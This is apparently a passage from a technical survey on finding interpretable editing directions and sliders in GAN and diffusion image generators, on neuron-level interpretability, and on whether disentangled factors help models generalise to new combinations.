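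Both methods also rank directions by size of effect, so a direction that changes the background, pose and lighting together may well rank above one that adds a small earring. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes GANSpace's directions as sometimes recognisable but often still entangled, and switches to a newer method for that reason.

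### Directions fitted to labels

If we already know which property we want, we can look for it directly. InterFaceGAN (Yujun Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier to label generated faces, for example as with or without glasses, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the latent vectors of the two groups. The editing direction is at right angles to this boundary.

The direction comes with a name, but it often brings other properties along. Older people wear glasses more often, so a glasses direction tends to age the face. As an illustration, suppose that two independent latent coordinates, *a* and *g*, set a face's age and its tendency to have glasses:

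age = *a*, glasses = 0.6*a* + 0.8*g*.

The boundary method gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), since this raises the glasses value fastest. A step of length 1 raises glasses by 1 and age by 0.6. Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of the direction that lies along the age direction, (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8). Moving along this new direction adds glasses without changing age.

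The example also shows a limit of GANSpace and SeFa. The direction that changes only glasses is (0, 1), and the one that changes only age is (0.8, −0.6). These aren't at right angles, so a method that requires its directions in this latent space to be at right angles can't find both. Subtraction is also limited, because it removes only the side effects that someone has labeled.

The same problem appears in diffusion models. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) made directions from the average representation of celebrity faces with each attribute, and warns that correlations in the dataset can affect the edited images. Some developers filter out the failures. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor, used sliders for properties such as surprise to make training examples, and kept only those in which the estimated gender stayed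 the same and the estimated age changed by at most three years.

### How far a direction works

Even a clean direction has a limited range. Ali Jahanian, Lucy Chai and Phillip Isola studied this in 2019 with edits that a program can perform exactly, such as zooming, shifting or brightening a picture. They looked for a direction *n* that minimised the average of

*L*(*g*(*z* + α*n*), edit(*g*(*z*), α)),

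where *L* measures the difference between two pictures. The generator therefore had to imitate the program using only its latent vector.

The imitation worked for moderate changes and failed for large ones. The limits were related to how much each property varied in the training pictures. For example, if nearly every fire engine in the training pictures is red, we shouldn't expect any direction to turn a fire engine convincingly blue. Adding transformed pictures to the training data extended the range, which is evidence that the data caused part of the limit.

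*FreeSliders* (2025) distinguishes a slider's range from its smoothness. An age slider might cover ages 20 to 100 but still fail to produce a believable 50-year-old.

### The middle layer of a diffusion model

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation, but they have no compact latent vector to search. They start from random noise as large as the picture, or as a compressed version of it. Many of them remove the noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture's representation to a small middle layer and then enlarges it. In 2023, Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh used the activations in this middle layer, which they called *h*-space, as a substitute for the latent vector. They showed that shifting these activations could add a smile or change a person's age.

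A simple shift has almost no effect, because each denoising step uses the network's noise estimate, ε, twice. In the version without added randomness,

*x*ₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ (*x*ₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε)/√αₜ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε,

where αₜ runs from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. The first part contains the network's prediction of the clean picture, and the second puts some noise back. If αₜ is 0.50 and αₜ₋₁ is 0.52, a change in ε has a weight of −0.72 in the first part and +0.69 in the second, so only −0.03 remains. Kwon and colleagues used the shifted activations in the first part only, which in this example makes the effect about 25 times larger.

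One approach trains a small network to produce the shift for each attribute, using a text description of the desired change. Using PCA instead has been less successful. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* applies PCA to a different space, the representations that guide its diffusion model, and reports directions that are less disentangled and less interpretable than those in GANs.

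Adding a shift to *h* can also damage the picture. A shift at right angles to *h* and half as long makes the activations 12% larger. Their size normally correlates with that of the activations that bypass the middle layer, and breaking this correlation causes visible faults. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate *h* without changing its length.

The direction of rotation comes from StyleGAN, which reconstructs a photograph and then redraws it with one StyleSpace channel changed. A second network learns to turn the difference between the reconstruction and the edited picture into a rotation of *h*. Using the original photograph instead of the reconstruction would add StyleGAN's reconstruction errors to the difference. The method combines StyleGAN's controls with the better picture quality of diffusion, but any entanglement in the chosen channel will carry over.

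### Sliders for text-to-image models

A slider usually changes the generator's weights. The standard technique is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + α*BA*, where *B* and *A* are small trained matrices and α is the slider's position. Moving the slider therefore sweeps many weights at once along a trained direction. Concept Sliders, the best-known version, trains each adapter on opposing prompts or paired pictures.

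Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find sliders without a list of properties:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster".
2. Convert them into feature vectors with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.
3. Run PCA on the vectors.
4. For each principal component, train an adapter whose effect on the CLIP features points in that direction.

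Finding 64 sliders takes under two hours on one graphics processor. People compared grids of pictures made with random sets of three sliders to grids from the unmodified generator, a fast version of SDXL. They preferred the slider grids for diversity in 72% of comparisons and for usefulness in 66%. This is good evidence that the sliders add variety, but it doesn't show that each slider changes only one thing, because a slider that changed five things at once would also add variety.

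Gandikota and colleagues keep components at right angles to give sliders distinct meanings, but PCA mixes correlated properties. If redness and sportiness vary equally among generated cars and have a correlation of 0.6, the first component is an equal mixture of the two, as in generator B, and accounts for 80% of their variation.

The adapters are also weak evidence about how the generator is organised, because adjusting many weights together can probably produce almost any small change. A successful slider shows that the generator can make the change but doesn't establish that it already had a separate control for it.

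Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, avoid both CLIP's picture features and changes to the weights. They take two pictures generated from the same prompt, add noise to the first, and ask how the embedding of one word (the list of numbers that represents it) should change to make the denoised result more like the second. The answer is a gradient,

2*J*ᵀ(*f* − *z*₂),

where *f* is the model's current prediction, *z*₂ is the second picture in compressed form, and *J* describes how *f* responds to the embedding. Differences that the word can't control drop out. They collect 10,000 gradients and break them into directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

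They tested this on a small diffusion model that draws shapes with known properties. The directions they found covered at least 94% of the true space of changes for each shape. About 95% of the space they found was correct for the square and the triangle, but this fell to 73% for the circle because they kept eight dimensions when only six were real. Both measures compare spaces, so they don't show whether the directions are the right axes. Generator B would score 100% on both because its controls cover exactly the same space as A's.

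On SDXL, moving along these directions changed pictures about three times as much as random movements of the same length. In 97% of picture pairs, a vision-language model classified the intended subject, rather than the background or style, as the main thing that changed, compared with 94% for SliderSpace. This result shows that changes to a cat mostly stay on the cat, but not that a direction changes the cat's fur without changing its size. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may have no clear interpretation.

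### Naming the directions

The user studies in SliderSpace and ELROND covered qualities such as diversity, usefulness and creativity, so they don't show how many directions people could name. SliderSpace used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label its sliders from example pictures, but a language model will usually supply a label even when a slider changes several things at once.

Allada and Yanardag (2026) also used models as judges in *RankT2I*. They had GPT-5 describe what each direction did, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the pictures matched the description. SliderSpace scored 0.52 and an earlier method, NoiseCLR, scored 0.55. Some directions were near-duplicates. For example, three of NoiseCLR's first directions for faces appeared to add a green tie to the same man.

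Their own method scored 0.82, but it starts from named edits. A vision-language model lists possible edits, an image editor tries each one, and an algorithm picks a varied set of those that worked. This gives the method an advantage in scoring, because the descriptions used were the instructions that had produced the pictures. The method can't find a change that the vision-language model didn't list.

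Text has a part in most of these methods, even those described as unsupervised:

| Method | What moves | Where labels or text come in |
|---|---|---|
| GANSpace and SeFa | Latent vector | Only when a person names the directions |
| InterFaceGAN | Latent vector | Labels for each attribute |
| Kwon and colleagues | Middle-layer activations | A description of each edit |
| Sun and colleagues | Middle-layer activations | A vision-language model or a person selects StyleGAN channels |
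| SliderSpace | Weights | The prompt, and the captions that trained CLIP |
| ELROND | A word's embedding | The prompt |
| RankT2I | The editing instruction | A model's list of possible edits |

SliderSpace doesn't need CLIP's caption training, since it performed about as well with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures alone. But text-to-image generators also learn from many captions. Separate captions such as "a red car" and "an old car" act as rough labels for colour and age. A slider that changes only one factor in such a generator is therefore poor evidence that factors separate without supervision. The GAN results are better evidence because those generators learned from pictures without captions.

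### How selective sliders are

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) compares sliders for the direction of light, measured as the average brightness of the right half of a picture minus that of the left. The comparison used 553 prompts and five slider positions. Selectivity is the average change in this measurement divided by the average of the largest change in any of five others, such as contrast and saturation, each relative to its natural range. A sweep through the slider positions counts as ordered if the light moves fairly steadily in the requested direction.

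| Slider | Selectivity, SDXL | Ordered sweeps, SDXL | Selectivity, FLUX | Ordered sweeps, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.45 | 33.5% | not tested | not tested |
| AttributeControl | 0.50 | 18.4% | 0.60 | 20.3% |
| FreeSliders | 0.50 | 26.2% | 2.99 | 98.2% |
| Measured Sliders | 1.76 | 98.9% | 3.36 | 99.8% |

On SDXL, all the earlier sliders had a selectivity of about 0.5 or less, so some other property typically changed at least twice as much as the light. The sliders passed the ordering test more often than the 4% or so expected from random orderings, so they had some systematic effect. But the average correlation between slider position and lighting was close to zero, so the sweeps that failed must have tended to move the light the opposite way, with the same slider moving it right in some pictures and left in others.

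Measured Sliders did much better because its training rewards a change in the chosen measurement and penalises changes in the others. The test uses nearly the same measurements as the training, which is the main weakness of the comparison. A slider could score well by darkening the left half of a picture without moving any light source. The test also doesn't measure changes to a person's identity or pose.

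Results on FLUX, a newer text-to-image model, suggest that earlier methods don't always perform this poorly. FreeSliders, which needs no training, came close to Measured Sliders on that model, but both changed the pictures considerably. The average similarity between slider positions was about 0.79, compared with 0.94 or more on SDXL.

### Neurons or other directions

All these searches are based on the assumption that individual neurons are the wrong controls, usually because many neurons each respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Several studies from 2026 challenge this, mainly in language models.

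In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata also retrained an old image classifier, InceptionV1, with modern changes to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Cammarata says the 90% figure is rough because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it and on what counts as one job.

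For control, what a neuron does matters more than what it responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested what neurons contribute to a language model's output by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

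The same study found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This resembles high disentanglement with low completeness, because each factor is spread across many neurons, most of which affect nothing else. If 20 neurons each opened a mouth slightly and did nothing else, sweeping any one of them would change only the mouth, and only slightly. The best control would be a direction that moves all 20 together.

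Other results also suggest that neurons are useful but not sufficient individually. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a language model, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. For each token (a word or part of one), the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

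Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering a language model with selected neurons works about as well as using trained methods. None of these studies tested an image generator, and the neurons of a trained skull copy clearly did not control separate features cleanly. StyleSpace is more relevant, since its coordinates belong to individual channels and the best of them are cleaner than general directions in *w*. *GAN Dissection* fits the same pattern, because removing trees required turning off several units that each mainly drew trees.

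## Whether separate factors help with new combinations

A sweep starts from a picture that the generator already draws well, so it mostly tests settings close to the training data. People often hope that separate controls will also help with new combinations. For example, if a generator has learned to draw squares only on the left and ellipses on both sides, separate controls for shape and position should let it draw a square on the right.

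Separate controls don't guarantee this. Let *s* be 0 for an ellipse and 1 for a square, and let *p* be 0 for left and 1 for right. Training includes every combination except *s* = *p* = 1. If a generator *g*(*s*, *p*) draws the three training pictures perfectly, then so does

*g*(*s*, *p*) + *s* × *p* × *e*,

where *e* can be any change to the picture, because *s* × *p* is zero in all three. Both generators have separate inputs for shape and position, and sweeps that start from the ellipse on the left look the same in both. They differ only in the square on the right, which depends on the biases of the architecture and the training method. A sweep that moved the square from left to right would reveal the difference, but only because it enters the missing combination.

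### Leaving combinations out of training

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this systematically on dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained VAEs with some combinations missing, then asked them to reconstruct pictures of those combinations. On dSprites, they used three kinds of gap:

| Type of test | Missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
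| Recombination-to-element | Small ellipses in the bottom right corner, rotated by 120° to 240° | Success |
| Recombination-to-range | All squares in the right half | Failure |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half | Failure |

The ellipse test removes one of 243 combinations, if each of the five factors is divided into three ranges of values. The square test removes about a sixth of the pictures. Extrapolation is not really a test of combining factors, because the training pictures show nothing in the tested positions.

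The models were an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with two penalty strengths and FactorVAEs with three. Montero and colleagues trained each from three random starting points and reported the most disentangled run. They scored disentanglement with the DCI method, using a linear probe. Scores varied widely but had no visible relation to success on new combinations. The more disentangled models typically replaced a missing square with the most similar shape they had seen at that position, while the entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the right place.

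None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers also trained a decoder with the true factor values as input. It still drew the wrong shape. This is the study's most informative result, because imperfect separation in the latent vector can't explain it.

The task might also have been too easy to require combining anything, so in another experiment the model received two pictures and an instruction, such as "take the shape from the second picture and everything else from the first". The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

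| Type of test | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The two models that failed also had lower disentanglement, so this table alone doesn't show how much that contributed to the failures and how much the larger gap did. The results from the decoder with true factor values are better evidence on this question.

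All the models passed the ellipse test, probably because training included ellipses that were only slightly larger or at a slightly different angle. A model can handle such small differences by interpolating between similar pictures, whether or not its factors are separate. This may explain some earlier reports of success. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) likewise says that the early VAE results did not hold up across levels of difficulty.

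### Factors that affect the same pixels

When a model reconstructs a new combination badly, the decoder may be at fault, or the encoder may have given the picture the wrong latent vector. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained models on the two-picture task until disentanglement typically exceeded 0.95. They found that the encoder often placed combinations missing from training near familiar ones. Encoders trained without a decoder to output the true factor values made similar mistakes. Together with the 2021 result, this shows that encoders and decoders can each fail on their own.

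The same models succeeded when the missing combination involved the colours of the floor and the wall. These colours affect different pixels, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same ones. If a picture is the sum of a floor picture and a wall picture, it has no extra term *s* × *p* × *e*, so three combinations determine the fourth. The same sum fails for shape and position, because adding the square on the left to the ellipse on the right, then subtracting the ellipse on the left, gives a picture with two objects and possibly a hole instead of a square on the right.

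The comparison is somewhat uneven because the missing floor and wall colours made up about 6% of Shapes3D, while the missing combinations of shape and object colour made up roughly twice that. But models also succeeded on MPI3D when the missing combinations involved object shape and background colour, which supports the shared-pixel explanation.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied an even simpler case. Their decoders received the exact coordinates of one blurry spot, with separate inputs for *x* and *y*, and had to draw it. Training included every value of each coordinate but no spots in a central square. When given coordinates inside that square, the networks overlaid pictures from training, producing several spots that lined up with the correct *x* or *y*.

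To see where the separation broke down, the researchers measured how each layer's activations changed when the spot moved a little. Let *gₓₓ* and *g_yy* be the squared lengths of the changes caused by moving *x* and *y*, and let *gₓ_y* be their dot product. The score is

1 − |*gₓ_y*| / (|*gₓₓ*| + |*g_yy*|).

The score is 1 if the changes are at right angles, and it can't fall below 0.5. It declined through the layers, so the decoders mixed coordinates that were completely separate in the input.

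Two remedies worked. In one, each coordinate value had its own two-dimensional pattern, and penalties favored simple patterns. The patterns turned into vertical and horizontal stripes, and the network could draw spots in a corner missing from the training data. Without the penalties, error was lowest on familiar positions and highest on new ones.

The other remedy was to change the training data. Liang and colleagues trained networks on pictures of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network trained on stripes alone drew crossed stripes at new positions, and adding a modest number of spots to the training data taught it to draw a spot where the stripes cross. Networks trained only on spots needed a number of examples that grew with the cube of the image's width to get the position right in at least 90% of pictures, so doubling the width required about eight times as many examples.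 With stripes included, the number grew in proportion to the width.

Stripes suit this task unusually well, because a round blurry spot is exactly a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one. "Squareness" is harder to picture without a position. Even so, the result shows that how a network combines factors matters as much as whether it receives them separately.

### Learning speed and separate networks

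Separate factors can be useful even if they don't enable a network to handle new combinations. Studies of abstract visual reasoning and other later tasks found benefits. Montero and colleagues describe these as mainly better sample efficiency, meaning that a network needs fewer examples to learn a later task. But Liang and colleagues list the 2019 study of 12,000 VAEs among those that found no significant advantage, or even harm.

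Earlier results on new combinations were also mixed. In a 2016 study by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, a model of short-term memory succeeded on lists that included new words only when its units had become highly selective for letters. In 2020, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks that invented their own languages could describe new combinations whether those languages were entangled or disentangled, provided the training set was rich enough. The more compositional languages were easier to learn, which again suggests a benefit for learning speed.

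Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger evaluation in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. These networks predict the factors in an image but don't generate images, so the results concern encoding. Unlike most VAEs, the classifiers were trained with complete labels.

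The difficulty of each test depends on *c*, the largest number of factors for which training includes every combination of values. Suppose the labels cover size, shape and colour. With *c* = 2, training includes every pair of values, such as "small cube" and "blue cube", but some triples are missing, such as "small blue cube". With *c* = 1, training includes every single value, but some pairs are missing, so there might be no blue cubes of any size. With *c* = 0, some single values are missing.

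No model handled *c* = 0 properly. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models reached about 100% when only combinations of more than two values were missing, but did poorly at *c* = 1. The amount and variety of training data stayed the same across these tests, so the difference came from how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. This fits the earlier suggestion that networks often rely on similarity.

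Giving each factor its own network beat the best ordinary architecture by an average of 21 percentage points, but it multiplied the number of weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore tried giving each factor a separate first layer and sharing most of the rest of the network. The table shows the percentage of new combinations for which each network identified every factor correctly.

| Network | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
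|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Separate first layers | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Separate networks | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

I-RAVEN consists of visual puzzles, and CLEVR of rendered scenes with simple objects. Separate first layers added only 6% to 16% more weights and raised accuracy by 23 points on average over all six datasets. Without I-RAVEN, the average gain would be about 17 points. An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right, so a network that names each of six factors correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 53%.

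These gains are compatible with the VAE results. The VAEs separated factors in one layer and could mix them again in later layers, while the classifiers used separate weights for at least part of the computation. Separation seems more helpful when the network also processes the factors separately.

### How diffusion models learn combinations

Diffusion models can sometimes handle much larger gaps. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained one on simple objects with two shapes, two colours and two sizes. Three input numbers specified what to draw, which avoids the ambiguities of text. Training included large red circles and the three kinds of object that differ from them in one respect: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The other four combinations were missing.

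The model learned to draw all four combinations, in a consistent order. At around 20 epochs (passes through the training data), it began to draw correct colours for combinations that differ from a training example in one respect. At around 40 epochs, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training example in at least two respects. Colour was the last factor the model learned to draw correctly, since most training objects were red.

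The researchers measured accuracy by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were correct. Suppose that shape and size are each right with probability 0.95, while the probability for colour rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The average of the three rises from 0.65 to 0.95, but the product rises from 0.05 to 0.86. A sudden new ability can therefore come from ordinary progress on the last missing factor.

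They also give a simple model of this. If a network has probability *p* of learning each of *n* abilities at every step, independently of the others, the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05, one ability has a 64% chance of being in place after 20 steps, but the chance that all three are in place is only 26%. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%.

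The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. When the only small objects were blue triangles, the model drew small triangles even when the input specified small circles. This was a reasonable generalization, because nothing in training distinguished "small" from "small triangle". Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct the mistake, and adding small circles made the model forget other things it had learned.

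It is not clear why this model succeeded where the VAEs and the spot-drawing networks failed. Diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues had earlier found that diffusion models also overlay familiar spots when asked for one in a new position. Having only two values per factor may have made the task easier. On photographs of celebrities, Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning, with exceptions, and some combinations did not reach full accuracy in the available training time.

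### Steering before prompts work

A model may be able to draw a combination before its normal input can produce it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each. They then tested small blue circles throughout training in three ways:

- They gave the model the ordinary input for "small" and "blue".
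- They changed the model's activations directly, by adding or subtracting the parts that correspond to particular concepts.
- They exaggerated the colour input, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) for red, green and blue.

With ordinary inputs, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. Both ways of steering worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. An output counted as correct only if both its size and colour were right, so the steering did not simply turn everything blue.

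Neither kind of steering worked when applied much earlier in training. This suggests that steering did not supply the missing ability by itself, since it should then have worked at any stage. Park and colleagues also took the input-processing part of the network from the end of training and inserted it into earlier versions. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary inputs, this worked from about the same point in training as steering did. Later training therefore seems mainly to connect the input to an ability that the rest of the network already has.

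The gap can last much longer on photographs. In one experiment on celebrity faces, the missing combination was women with hats. Accuracy under direct changes to the activations rose at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary inputs still did not reliably produce the combination after 2 million. Testing only the inputs would lead someone to wrongly conclude that the model could not generate women with hats.

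Incomplete descriptions can have a similar effect. When the researchers hid the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles, the model increasingly treated redness as part of being a triangle. When the word was missing from half of these descriptions, three of five runs still failed to draw blue triangles from ordinary inputs after 2,000 steps, but with exaggerated colour inputs the models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

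Learning speed also depended on how much each factor changed the picture. The models learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more strongly, and size faster when the sizes differed more. While still learning, the models tended to draw the training example that matched the requested combination on the more visible factor.

### What behaviour reveals about large models

Kumar and colleagues give several examples of large models that apply a skill in one context but not another. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. Given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it incorrectly answered ten every time. They argue that addition shouldn't depend on the objects, so GPT-3 must have used different procedures for the two questions.

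Their image example comes from the generator that OpenAI released with GPT-4o in March 2025. It could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but failed to draw an ape doing the same. In one attempt, the ape had two extra thumbs and only three fingers. In April 2025, GPT-4o could also replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but made mistakes when doing the same with the words in a sentence.

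These models are now old, so the examples are useful as history and as illustrations of the argument, but they do not show what AI can do today. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 already answered the counting question correctly with every kind of object, and they accept that a later model could fix any particular error.

The failures don't show what was wrong inside the models. GPT-3 could have had a single procedure for addition that received the wrong numbers in the question about animals. The image generator could have had a single representation of an extra thumb that didn't combine well with the shape of an ape's hand. The spot-drawing networks failed in this way even though their two inputs were perfectly separate. A model may also have had an ability that the prompt didn't activate, as happened with women in hats.

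In the word task, changing "I" to "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, so a model that strongly tends to produce correct grammar will also change "am". Lists of numbers have no grammar, so this conflict doesn't arise there. The error could mean that grammar interferes with following instructions, as Kumar and colleagues also suggest, but a model could make it even if it used the same procedure to replace words and numbers.

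Three trials of one wording are also a small sample. A model with an even chance of answering each question correctly would get one right all three times and the other wrong all three times in about 1 of 32 attempts. That is unlikely for a single pair of questions, but much less surprising if someone tries many pairs and reports the most striking ones.

Success doesn't show how a network is organised any more than failure does. GPT-4 could have a single procedure for counting objects, or several that now all give the right answer. The network trained by gradient descent to draw the skull is a clear example of a disorganised network that produces correct output.

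Studies of a model's internal computations are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a network trained on the board game Othello used many narrow rules for particular squares, and that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. The Othello rules look more like fracture than the estimate does. A model that estimated in the same way for pencils, chickens and calculus would have a unified method, though it may be an inelegant one.

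For the counting example, a researcher could find the activations that represent the total for pencils, change them, and see whether the same change alters the total for chickens. If it did across many objects and wordings, that would be good evidence that the network uses the same mechanism to count different things. Asking more counting questions could show that the answers are reliable, but not whether the same mechanism produces them.

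### Whether broader training unifies what small experiments leave fractured

Large models train on far more examples of each regularity than the skull copy did, so they may replace several partial methods with one. Kumar and colleagues call this change "holistic unification" and think it may have happened with counting between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The faster generalisation in modular division shows that a small network can move from memorised answers to something that works on new problems.

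The controlled experiments give this idea some support. The diffusion model learned four new combinations from four old ones, and adding stripes changed how networks drew spots. In both cases, though, the factors varied separately in the training data. More data of the same kind might not help as much. Camposampiero and colleagues trained some classifiers for up to 240 times as many steps without a comparable improvement, and classifiers pretrained on a large collection of photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch. These were image classifiers using mostly artificial pictures, so the results are only weak evidence about large language models.

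Even if broad training unifies common skills, it may leave rare ones fractured. Kumar and colleagues point out that new scientific ideas and new kinds of art necessarily have few examples. A model could have one good method for everyday arithmetic and still use disconnected tricks in a new field. But a unified method learned from common examples might carry over to rare ones, which is much of the reason for wanting it. To test this, researchers would need to find a skill that is common in some contexts and rare in others, change the model's internal computation in the common cases, and check whether the rare ones change too.
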